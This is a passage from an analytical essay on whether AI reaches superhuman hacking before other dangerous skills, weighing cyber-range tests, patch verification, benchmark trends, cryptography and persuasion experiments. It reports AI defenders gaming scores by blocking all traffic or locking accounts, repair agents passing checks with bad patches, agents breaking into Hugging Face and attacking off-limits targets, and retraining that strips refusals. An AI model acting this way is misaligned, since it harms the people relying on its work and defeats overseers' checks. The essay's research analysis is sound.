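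AISI tested agents on a version of its own platform with the same defenses as the one its researchers use every day. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, but a more advanced system identified some of their aggressive behavior as abnormal. As at Organizations A and B, the outcome depended heavily on the defender.

The evidence therefore supports premise 3 strongly for finding and exploiting flaws in software an attacker can copy, but much more weakly for operating inside a network whose staff actively defend it.

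### Giving detection a score

Someone who accepts all this could reply that trainers only need to reward stealth too. A cyber range can include defenders, and a program can record whether they caught the attacker.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) shows in a small simulation that a reward can include a penalty for getting caught. The attacking agent gained 100 points for a successful exploit and lost 80 for falling into a trap, and the defending agent's scores were the reverse. The defender soon dominated, but the simulation covered only one machine with 10 to 15 entry points, so this outcome is weak evidence about real networks.

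It also shows a difficulty. Ignoring smaller costs, an attempt that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a trap is worth making when

100p − 80(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 44%. If the trap cost 20 points instead of 80, the agent should go ahead at anything above 17%. The penalty decides how cautious the agent becomes, and no automatic check can determine the right penalty. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years needs a high one, while a ransomware gang will announce itself to the victim anyway. Trainers can still choose a figure, or train with several, so the difficulty is not fatal.

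### Ranges with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) is the largest published test with defenders on realistic networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four networks, first unopposed and then against AI agents that could close weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond. On the first two networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags. On the other two, which came from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments, the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over.

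| Network | Without defenders | With the best defense by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags |
| Company network, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | 0 machines |
| Company exercise, about 20 machines | 11 machines | 45% fewer machines |

The defender's placement made a large difference. On the 30-machine network, an agent guarding one machine barely helped, and the attacker still took 18 to 21 flags. One agent with control over every machine stopped the attack completely and cost $1.31. Thirty agents, one on each machine, did equally well but cost $63.

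These results overstate how well the defenders did. They had administrator passwords and, in the two military-grade exercises, full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start. On the 30-machine network they won by blocking all traffic, which made every server unreachable. A real company that did this would have shut down its own business, but it counted as a perfect defense because the score was the number of flags captured. This is the same kind of reward hacking that trainers of attacking agents struggle with, and McFadden and colleagues warn of a similar case in which a defending agent protects a network by locking every account. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes one of the two defending models, and others work for the company that supplied the exercises.

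That company's smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did in the company exercise. It then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. As at Organization A, detection did little good without an effective response.

The test is also weaker evidence about evasion than it seems. On the first two networks, the defenders succeeded mainly by closing weaknesses or blocking traffic before the attacker got in, so the attacker had little chance to show whether it could hide. Nobody had trained the attacker against defenders, either. AISI has not yet published results from the defended ranges it plans, and its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, had automatic protection but no security team.

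### What it would cost

If detection can be scored, the main remaining obstacle is cost. Xiaomi's training used about 30,000 attempts. Adding AI defenders to that many one-hour sessions on a 30-machine network would cost between $39,000 and $1.9 million at the prices Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paid, not counting the attacker or the machines. That is far more than the $121 Normann and colleagues spent. A leading AI company could easily afford it, but would need thousands of copies of the network to finish in a reasonable time. Good networks are also scarce, a problem an AISI researcher discusses in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

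A variety of defenders to train against would be harder to provide. In an experiment by McFadden and colleagues, a defending agent scored −19 against the attacker it had practiced on, where zero is the best possible score, and −104 against an attacker with a different strategy. With practice against both, the scores were −40 against the first attacker, which is worse than before, and −79 against the second, which is better. An attacking agent trained against a single AI defender would probably be just as brittle, and would learn that defender's habits instead of how to hide from people like the staff of Organization B.

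Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect cyber ranges with AI on both sides to stay difficult, because the defenders improve whenever the models do. This helps with training, since a trainer could keep matching the attacker with defenders of about its own strength, so that it wins only some of the time.

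## Whether attack is easier to check than defense

Training an AI attacker against AI defenders also improves the defenders, but automatic checks may still favor offense. In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, the security specialist Sergej Epp uses verifier's law to argue that they do, and he predicts that defense "will lose where verification is hard". An attack produces clear yes-or-no signals, such as whether the exploit worked or whether the attacker became root. Most defensive work lacks such signals. Judging whether a supplier is secure enough, for example, is subjective, takes weeks, and relies on what the supplier reports about itself. Similarly, an investigator who reconstructs a break-in from millions of log entries can easily think of explanations but struggles to confirm any of them.

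### The false-alarm calculation

Epp's main example is a system that watches a network for attacks. It examines a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

precision = 10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Staff would have to check about 1,000 alarms to find one malicious event. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

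Epp says that a model trained on this signal would learn garbage, which is true if the trainer treats every alarm as an attack. The calculation shows that attacks are rare, but a trainer can still check a detector's answers by staging attacks on a test network. The trainer knows which events belong to those attacks and can stage as many as the training needs.

The difference in how easily attack and defense can be checked is greater after training. An attacker on a real network usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked. A defender who misses an intruder may not find out, as happened at a federal agency where CISA's red team went unnoticed for five months. Defenders can therefore correct a detector's false alarms much more reliably than its misses once it is in use.

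### Checks that defenders can build

Epp thinks defenders can narrow the gap by building checks of their own. They can plant fake passwords that no honest employee has a reason to use, so that any use of one reveals an intruder. They can write rules that a program can test, such as one forbidding public access to a certain storage folder. They can also replay recorded attacks to see whether their detection rules flag them.

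Epp supports this by comparing two projects. Google's Sec-Gemini reached a precision of about 12% when it reconstructed attacks from logs. Microsoft's Project Ire, which judges whether Windows drivers are malicious, reached a precision of 98% and caught 83% of the malicious ones. Project Ire uses a second agent to check each claim against the output of analysis tools. Epp attributes the difference to this checking, but the tasks also differ, since a driver is a single file that an agent can take apart without time pressure.

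The 98% figure also depends on how many of the drivers were malicious. If half were, Project Ire must have falsely flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would do worse on Epp's million events than the detector in his example.

Some defensive tasks can be checked exactly. *Minerva* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models on threat intelligence tasks, in which they assign standard labels to attack techniques and weaknesses. A program compares the labels with an answer key and gives partial credit for near misses. This labeling is useful to defenders, but it is very different from detecting an intruder.

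In a comment on Epp's essay, a reader named Matthias pointed out a limit to all such checks. Attackers often use valid logins and ordinary administration tools, so their actions are malicious only in intent and break no rule that a program could test. He suggested that defenders also design networks to limit the damage when a check fails, for example by dividing them into small sections.

### Finding flaws helps both sides

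Several of Epp's clear signals come from finding and exploiting flaws, which defenders do too. A crash is as informative to a program's maintainer as to an attacker, and XBOW reported the flaws it found to the companies that could fix them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats fast feedback as a feature of the whole cyber domain, and lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do.

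Defensive skills can help attackers too, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo et al., 2025) gives examples. Analyzing the cause of a bug makes it easier to exploit, and better threat detectors help attackers develop ways to evade them. A developer could hardly train a model in these skills without also making it more useful to attackers.

Defenders could benefit first if they search for flaws before attackers do. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, imagine software makers running AI bug searches as a routine part of development and repairing flaws before release. But Potter and colleagues note that because an AI's search is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, and an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed.

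### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch.

The results below are for all teams combined. The semifinal counts come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and those for the final come from its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

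| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

Epp gives lower figures for the final, with 77% of the planted flaws found and 61% patched. These percentages fit DARPA's initial count of 70 planted flaws, which it later corrected to 63.

The systems patched a larger share of the flaws they found in the final (80%) than in the semifinal (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. If automatic checks helped only attackers, patching should have fallen behind finding.

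However, the flaws differed between the rounds, and many in the final were fairly easy. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional tool, which runs a program on many altered inputs, could find 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions. The systems did less well at repairing flaws that nobody had planted. According to the paper, the systems found 25 of these, rather than the 18 DARPA originally counted, and patched 12.

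### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

The two checks have to establish different kinds of claim:

- An exploit works if there is at least one input that gives the attacker what they want.
- A patch works if no input can trigger the flaw any more, and the program still does everything else it should.

A single successful run proves that an attack works, but testing can't prove that a large program has no exploitable flaws, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

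In practice, a verifier compiles the patched program, replays the known exploit and runs the program's own tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes these checks "plausible", because it could still be wrong. For instance, deleting an important function may stop the exploit but also remove a feature that users need.

Zhang, Park and colleagues measured how often patches that pass automatic checks fail human review. They gave two repair agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an exploit for each of the contest's flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check (38%), and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%). Some of the rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of fixing its cause, and one introduced a memory leak. Running the models cost $341, but the review took two person-weeks.

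Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones probably write better patches. But the checks have the same gap whichever model writes the patch, and reinforcement learning would reinforce any bad patches they accept. CyberGym's crash check seems less prone to accepting wrong answers. About 7% of the inputs it accepted triggered the wrong bug, although that figure comes from a newer model on a different task.

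*VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes a similar failure by human programmers, whose fix to PyYAML, a widely used Python library, still let attackers run their own code.

Training a model to repair vulnerabilities is even harder when there is no exploit to replay. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that trainers then often reward a patch for resembling the one a human wrote. This penalizes correct fixes that look different and can reward wrong ones that look similar.

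Better attackers can make the check on patches stronger. In *P2Patch* (2026), which covered 101 known flaws, an attacking agent tried to get around patches that had already passed the check and succeeded in 41% of runs. The researchers added each successful attack to those a patch had to block and had the repair agent try again. The share of unseen attacks that its patches blocked rose from 78% to 85% on one measure and from 42% to 63% on another.

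Training a model to repair software requires a capable attacker to tell good patches from bad ones, so progress in attack should improve defense too. This dependence also suggests that repair will tend to lag somewhat behind attack.

### Training agents to defend a network

Repairing programs is only part of defense. An agent that protects a running network has to remove intruders without disrupting the people who work there, and trainers have to combine both aims into a single score. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* gives a typical scheme that subtracts 2 points for a compromised machine, subtracts 1 for restoring a machine and adds 0.1 for doing nothing. This makes one compromised machine as bad as two restorations, whether the machine is a receptionist's laptop or the main server.

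Defenders can learn better from a simple yes-or-no reward than from a complicated one. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained small neural networks to defend simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. One reward gave a point whenever the attacker controlled no machines and took one away when the attacker controlled all of them. Under this reward, the attacker held an average of 2.0 machines, compared with 6.2 under a complicated reward of the usual kind. This is evidence against Epp, because whether a network is clean is as clear a question as whether an exploit worked.

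The advantage of the simple reward was much smaller in a more realistic simulator with 13 machines. The attacker held 1.29 machines on average when the defender got a point for keeping the network clean, compared with 1.41 under the standard reward. However, the defender with the simple reward let the attacker disrupt the most important server more often, 0.28 times per session compared with 0.03. A simple reward avoids arbitrary weights, but it doesn't account for which machines matter most.

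Penalizing the defender only for disaster worked badly. When the defender's only feedback was losing a point if the attacker took every machine, the attacker held 10.3 machines on average in the first simulator. Bates and colleagues point out that as the defender improves, it has fewer disasters to learn from. A defender also has no event that marks a final win, the way capturing a flag does for an attacker.

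These experiments all rely on a simulator that records which machines the attacker controls. A real network has no such record, and working out which machines are compromised is much of the defender's job. So trainers can check network defense automatically in simulation, but that check is largely unavailable once the agent is defending a real network.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that both attacked and defended in live contests. When a defense counted only if the agent also kept its services running, it found no statistically significant difference between success at defending and success at breaking in. This is evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers in that setting, though a small experiment can miss a real difference.

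### What experts expect

Potter and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners in AI and security who would benefit more from AI, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 100 (only defenders). The average answer was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten, so the respondents expected the attackers' advantage to shrink to almost nothing. They also expected autonomous AI attacks to come sooner than autonomous AI defense.

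Respondents disagreed widely around these averages. The ten-year answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so many respondents expected one side to be well ahead. About 29% thought defenders would gain more even within two years. Only 34 people completed the survey, and no question had more than 46 answers, so the ten-year average has a margin of error of at least 7 points. The researchers recruited respondents through colleagues, and the survey dates from 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

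The respondents' reasons also differ from Epp's. They said an attacker needs only one way in, can profit directly from it and can tolerate failed attempts, while a defender must protect everything and will be slow to trust an unreliable tool. They expected defenders to catch up through better data, steady investment and early access to new models. An expert could accept all of this without believing that attacks are easier to check.

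### Early offense or early vulnerability research

Epp's argument better supports the claim that AI will become superhuman early at vulnerability research, which serves both attackers and defenders, than the claim that it will do so at offense alone. Both sides can check a suspected flaw in the same way. Attackers have an advantage at the next step, because a single run can confirm that an exploit works but not that a patch does. The comparison is less clear inside a defended network, where attackers who want to stay hidden also lack a quick way to check whether they have succeeded.

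Equal progress in defense would not refute the claim that AI will master hacking before other dangerous skills, because the other skills in that comparison are persuasion and laboratory science. It would mainly weaken premise 6, that superhuman hacking is dangerous. If defenders usually find the same flaws first, repair them properly and install the patches in time, a model could be better than any human hacker and still do much less harm than its skill suggests.

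## Programming and mathematics as tests of the argument

If automatic checks explain why AI has improved so quickly at hacking, AI should have improved about as quickly at other skills that a computer can check. Programming and mathematics are the obvious comparisons. If either had lagged far behind, premise 5 would be in doubt, because something other than checkability would have to explain the lag.

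### Programming has kept pace

METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software work much as AISI does for hacking. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in late 2024. For hacking, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months over about the same period. At these rates, the programming horizon grows 7.2-fold in a year and the hacking horizon 5.9-fold.

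AI may therefore have improved slightly faster at programming than at hacking, but the difference is within the uncertainty of AISI's figure for hacking, and METR tested a slightly different set of models.

This match is expected if the argument is right, but it is weak support because hacking and software engineering overlap so much. AISI describes software engineering as related to hacking but broader, and hackers spend much of their time reading and writing code. Automatic checks could be driving both trends, or the two sets of tasks could largely measure the same skill.

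Claude Mythos Preview may be an exception to the match between progress in programming and in hacking. Adding it to METR's data shortens the doubling time for programming only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, but it did too well on AISI's hacking exercises for testers to measure its time horizon. It may have improved more at hacking than at programming, or AISI's exercises may have been too short.

### Mathematics may be ahead

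Mathematics is further from hacking than programming is, so it makes a better test. It also has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. This check does very well on two of the properties Wei lists, objective truth and low noise, but it can only pass or fail a finished proof.

Progress in mathematics has been at least as fast as in hacking. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems with definite answers. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu,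 announced perfect scores for their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. Alpöge published no ordinary paper with the proof, so mathematicians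 can be sure that the hypothesis is true but do not yet have a readable explanation of why.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the collaboration, in which the mathematician steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a person and an AI together can solve a problem no person had solved in 167 years, but weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

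Even so, no result in hacking is as clear. No published test has shown an AI beating the best human exploit writers on the same targets, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but 38% of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges. The two benchmarks have no common scale, so these scores don't show which skill is further along. Still, mathematics is a better candidate than hacking for the first field in which AI did something beyond the best human experts.

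### Equal checks, unequal skill

Capture-the-flag tasks all have the same kind of check, so comparing results across them holds the verifier constant. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of CAI, an agent system from 2025, with that of human experts on 54 such tasks. CAI was 774 times as fast at reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and 938 times as fast at forensics (reconstructing past events from digital traces). It took more than twice as long as the experts on cryptography puzzles and was also slower at exploiting memory errors.

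The largest of these ratios are hard to believe. People needed almost ten days in total for the tasks rated "very easy" and about three hours for those rated "insane", so the human times probably include long stretches when nobody was working. The company that makes CAI also employs most of the researchers. The results in the two categories where CAI lost are more credible, because idle time would have made the people look slower than they were.

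If CAI really was so uneven, a good verifier doesn't determine how skilled an AI becomes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute CAI's weakness in some categories to a lack of mathematical insight and of creativity in exploitation. If they are right, premise 5 is false in its strictest reading, because other differences mattered even within hacking. But those differences may have mattered only for a while, because AI has since become far better at both mathematics and exploitation.

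### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

A model could learn to hack by practicing, or it could pick up the skill while learning to program and reason. *AI 2027* assumed the second for its fictional Agent-1, and Anthropic says this happened with Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy".

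The improvement was very uneven. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Carlini and colleagues had models attack about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels, from a simple crash to full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the lowest two levels. It reached the highest level on ten fully patched programs, whereas Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

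*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by someone who trains AI models, offers a different explanation. The author suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Its scores rose enormously in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other areas, and in the author's experience a spike like that usually comes from targeted training. Anthropic already ran hacking tests as part of its safety checks and could have turned them into training exercises. The author calls this highly speculative and claims no inside information.

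A spike could also occur without targeted training. As with the 32-step attack, better reliability at each step has a large effect on a long task. If general training raised the success rate at each step of a 20-step exploit from 77% to 97%, the overall success rate would rise from about 0.5% to about 54%. Simple crashes take fewer steps, so they should increase much less, which is roughly what Carlini and colleagues found. But practice at writing exploits could produce the same pattern, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

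Anthropic knows how it trained the model and the blogger doesn't, which is a strong reason to favor Anthropic's account. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out all relevant training. A company can teach a model to repair vulnerabilities as part of ordinary programming without including any exercise it would call hacking. General skill is also essential in both accounts. In the blogger's version, the model succeeded at its first attacks because it had learned to program, and without those successes reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reinforce.

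OpenAI's models abruptly got better at hacking around the time they got better at programming. On capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model designed mainly for programming, scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). GPT-5.5, a general model, equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, a point that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes to people who doubt that Mythos Preview was special.

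### What specialized training adds

OpenAI also sells models with extra training in hacking. Comparing them with the general models they come from is the nearest thing to an experiment on the question. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August 2026, by training GPT-5.6 Sol to find zero-days, write exploits, and refuse fewer requests from security professionals. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the two models on four tests.

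| What the model had to do | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turn known flaws into working exploits (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Find new flaws in current open-source software and judge how serious they are | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Find serious flaws and write good reports about them | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Write full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, with more defenses on (ExploitBench) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

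OpenAI thinks the specialized model lost the third test because it sometimes wrote shorter reports, which is weak evidence about its hacking ability. The fourth loss is more informative. Sol solved the tasks with fewer tokens, and its lead shrank when OpenAI doubled the number of turns each model could take.

The training changed how often the model complied with requests far more than it changed the model's skill. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, and Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI rated both models below the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy. GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI launched the following month, was above that threshold.

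The next specialized model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Astra and released on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, calls it "a major leap in security research". Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company says the model beats Astra on most hacking tasks. An early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity.

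Irregular tested both models and found a smaller difference, judging them broadly comparable except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The Firefox result is impressive, but it can't show what the extra training added unless someone runs the same search with Astra.

Some of that training was meant to make the model attack only the targets a researcher had authorized, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI tested this by surrounding a difficult assignment with easy targets that were off limits. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Learning to leave easy targets alone might slightly lower a model's scores on some hacking tests, although Irregular's results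 don't suggest a large effect.

Small models gain much more from practice, as they did in Normann and colleagues' Linux experiment and in Xiaomi's training on known bugs. But Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on the same Linux machines without that training. A small model's gains can also be narrow. Xiaomi's smaller model learned to trigger bugs but could rarely exploit them.

So extra practice at hacking seems to add a lot to a weak model and fairly little to a strong one. That favors Anthropic's account, but a large reservation is that general models may have practiced hacking too, as Xiaomi's did. If Astra also did, GPT-6 Cyber may have added little because Astra had already learned most of what such exercises teach. A company could test this by training two copies of a large model that differed only in whether they practiced hacking, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

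### Whether developers could leave hacking out

If Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview, an AI company that removed every hacking exercise from its training would still end up with a model that was good at hacking, once the model was good enough at programming. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. A company can't easily give up the ability to patch, because customers want software without vulnerabilities.

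If *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* is right, leaving the exercises out would work better, but only for the company that did so. The April 2026 post argues that practice environments are the scarce ingredient, and that other laboratories and open-source developers can build them without enormous computing power. It predicts that existing open models could reach a similar level within a year. In either case, one developer's restraint would delay the spread of hacking skill rather than prevent it.

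Developers have more control over whether a model will use the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's requests for advanced attacks, even though it was about as capable as the specialized model that accepted them. But OpenAI removed most of those refusals with further training, and anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that define it) could try the same.

If hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming skill, it matters less that a computer can check hacking attempts (premise 2), because programming is the skill that needs a good verifier. Hacking then comes early because it is close to programming, which AI companies have the means and commercial reasons to improve. Commercial interest may also explain part of the progress in programming attributed to automatic checks, although companies also choose to invest in skills they know how to train.

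If reasoning learned from code and mathematics carries over to hacking, some of it might also carry over to designing experiments or changing people's minds. AI's hacking ability would then stay ahead of its ability in those areas only to the extent that hacking is closer to programming than they are.

Hacking could be the first checkable skill to do direct harm, even if AI surpasses the best mathematicians and programmers before it surpasses the best hackers. A successful attack often hurts someone, whereas a working program or a valid proof usually does not.

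### Cryptography

In cryptography, a mathematical discovery can itself be an attack. Encryption and digital signatures rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the factors of a very large number. Someone who discovers a fast way to solve one of these problems has found a weakness in every program that relies on it, however carefully the program was written.

Many attacks of this kind are easy to check. If a method recovers a secret key, the key will unlock the message. Other attacks would still take more computing power to run than anyone has, so researchers have to check the mathematics instead.

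AI has already produced results here, including one about a suspected backdoor. Some widely used American standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the seeds concealed a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

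In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the companies said that they had restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research, but their statement announced no pause. Removing every hacking exercise from a model's training would not solve this problem, because the model could still find such weaknesses through mathematical skill alone.

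## Compared with persuasion

According to premise 4, persuasion lacks the automatic checks that programming and mathematics have, so AI should have mastered it later than hacking.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on October 25, 2023 that he expected AI to surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post that appears in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He gave no reasons. He was comparing persuasion with general intelligence, not hacking, so he could be right even if hacking comes first. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he explained why he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose.

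A commenter on the blog post *slightly super persuasion will do* guessed that AI would surpass people at mathematics and programming long before persuasion. The commenter thought that the human mind is already heavily optimized for persuasion and that a model would wait a long time for feedback on its attempts to persuade. However, the commenter doubted this guess because models already seemed fairly persuasive.

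### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

People's ratings vary a lot, so a small effect is hard to detect. The number of people needed in each group is

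n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the shift the researchers want to detect. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real shift) z₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a shift of 2 points, n is about 2,450, so the whole experiment needs about 4,900 people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, the conversations alone would cost about £13,700, whereas a program can check a flag in a fraction of a second for almost nothing.

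Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for what each person thought beforehand. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, about 880 people per group are enough.

A trainer also doesn't need to be this certain about every attempt, because reinforcement learning works as long as better attempts score higher on average. But if one message is 2 points more persuasive than another, and the trainer tries each on one person, the better message would score higher only about 52% of the time. The trainer could still make progress, but only with a huge number of conversations.

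It is also unclear whether to reward a model for changing attitudes or behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across two experiments with 14,779 people, it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. A model rewarded for changing attitudes might therefore not learn to make people act.

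Testers can't avoid the problem by judging the model's words alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Automated tests are still among the most common because testers can run them regularly, according to the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*.

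### AI against champion debaters

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context between the studies. Most of those studies did not use experts with strong incentives to win.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted opinion compared with a control conversation, and how much further the AI models shifted it.

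| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results. Across the experiments with debaters and members of the public, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the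 AI average.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The rules may have exaggerated the gap, because debaters couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

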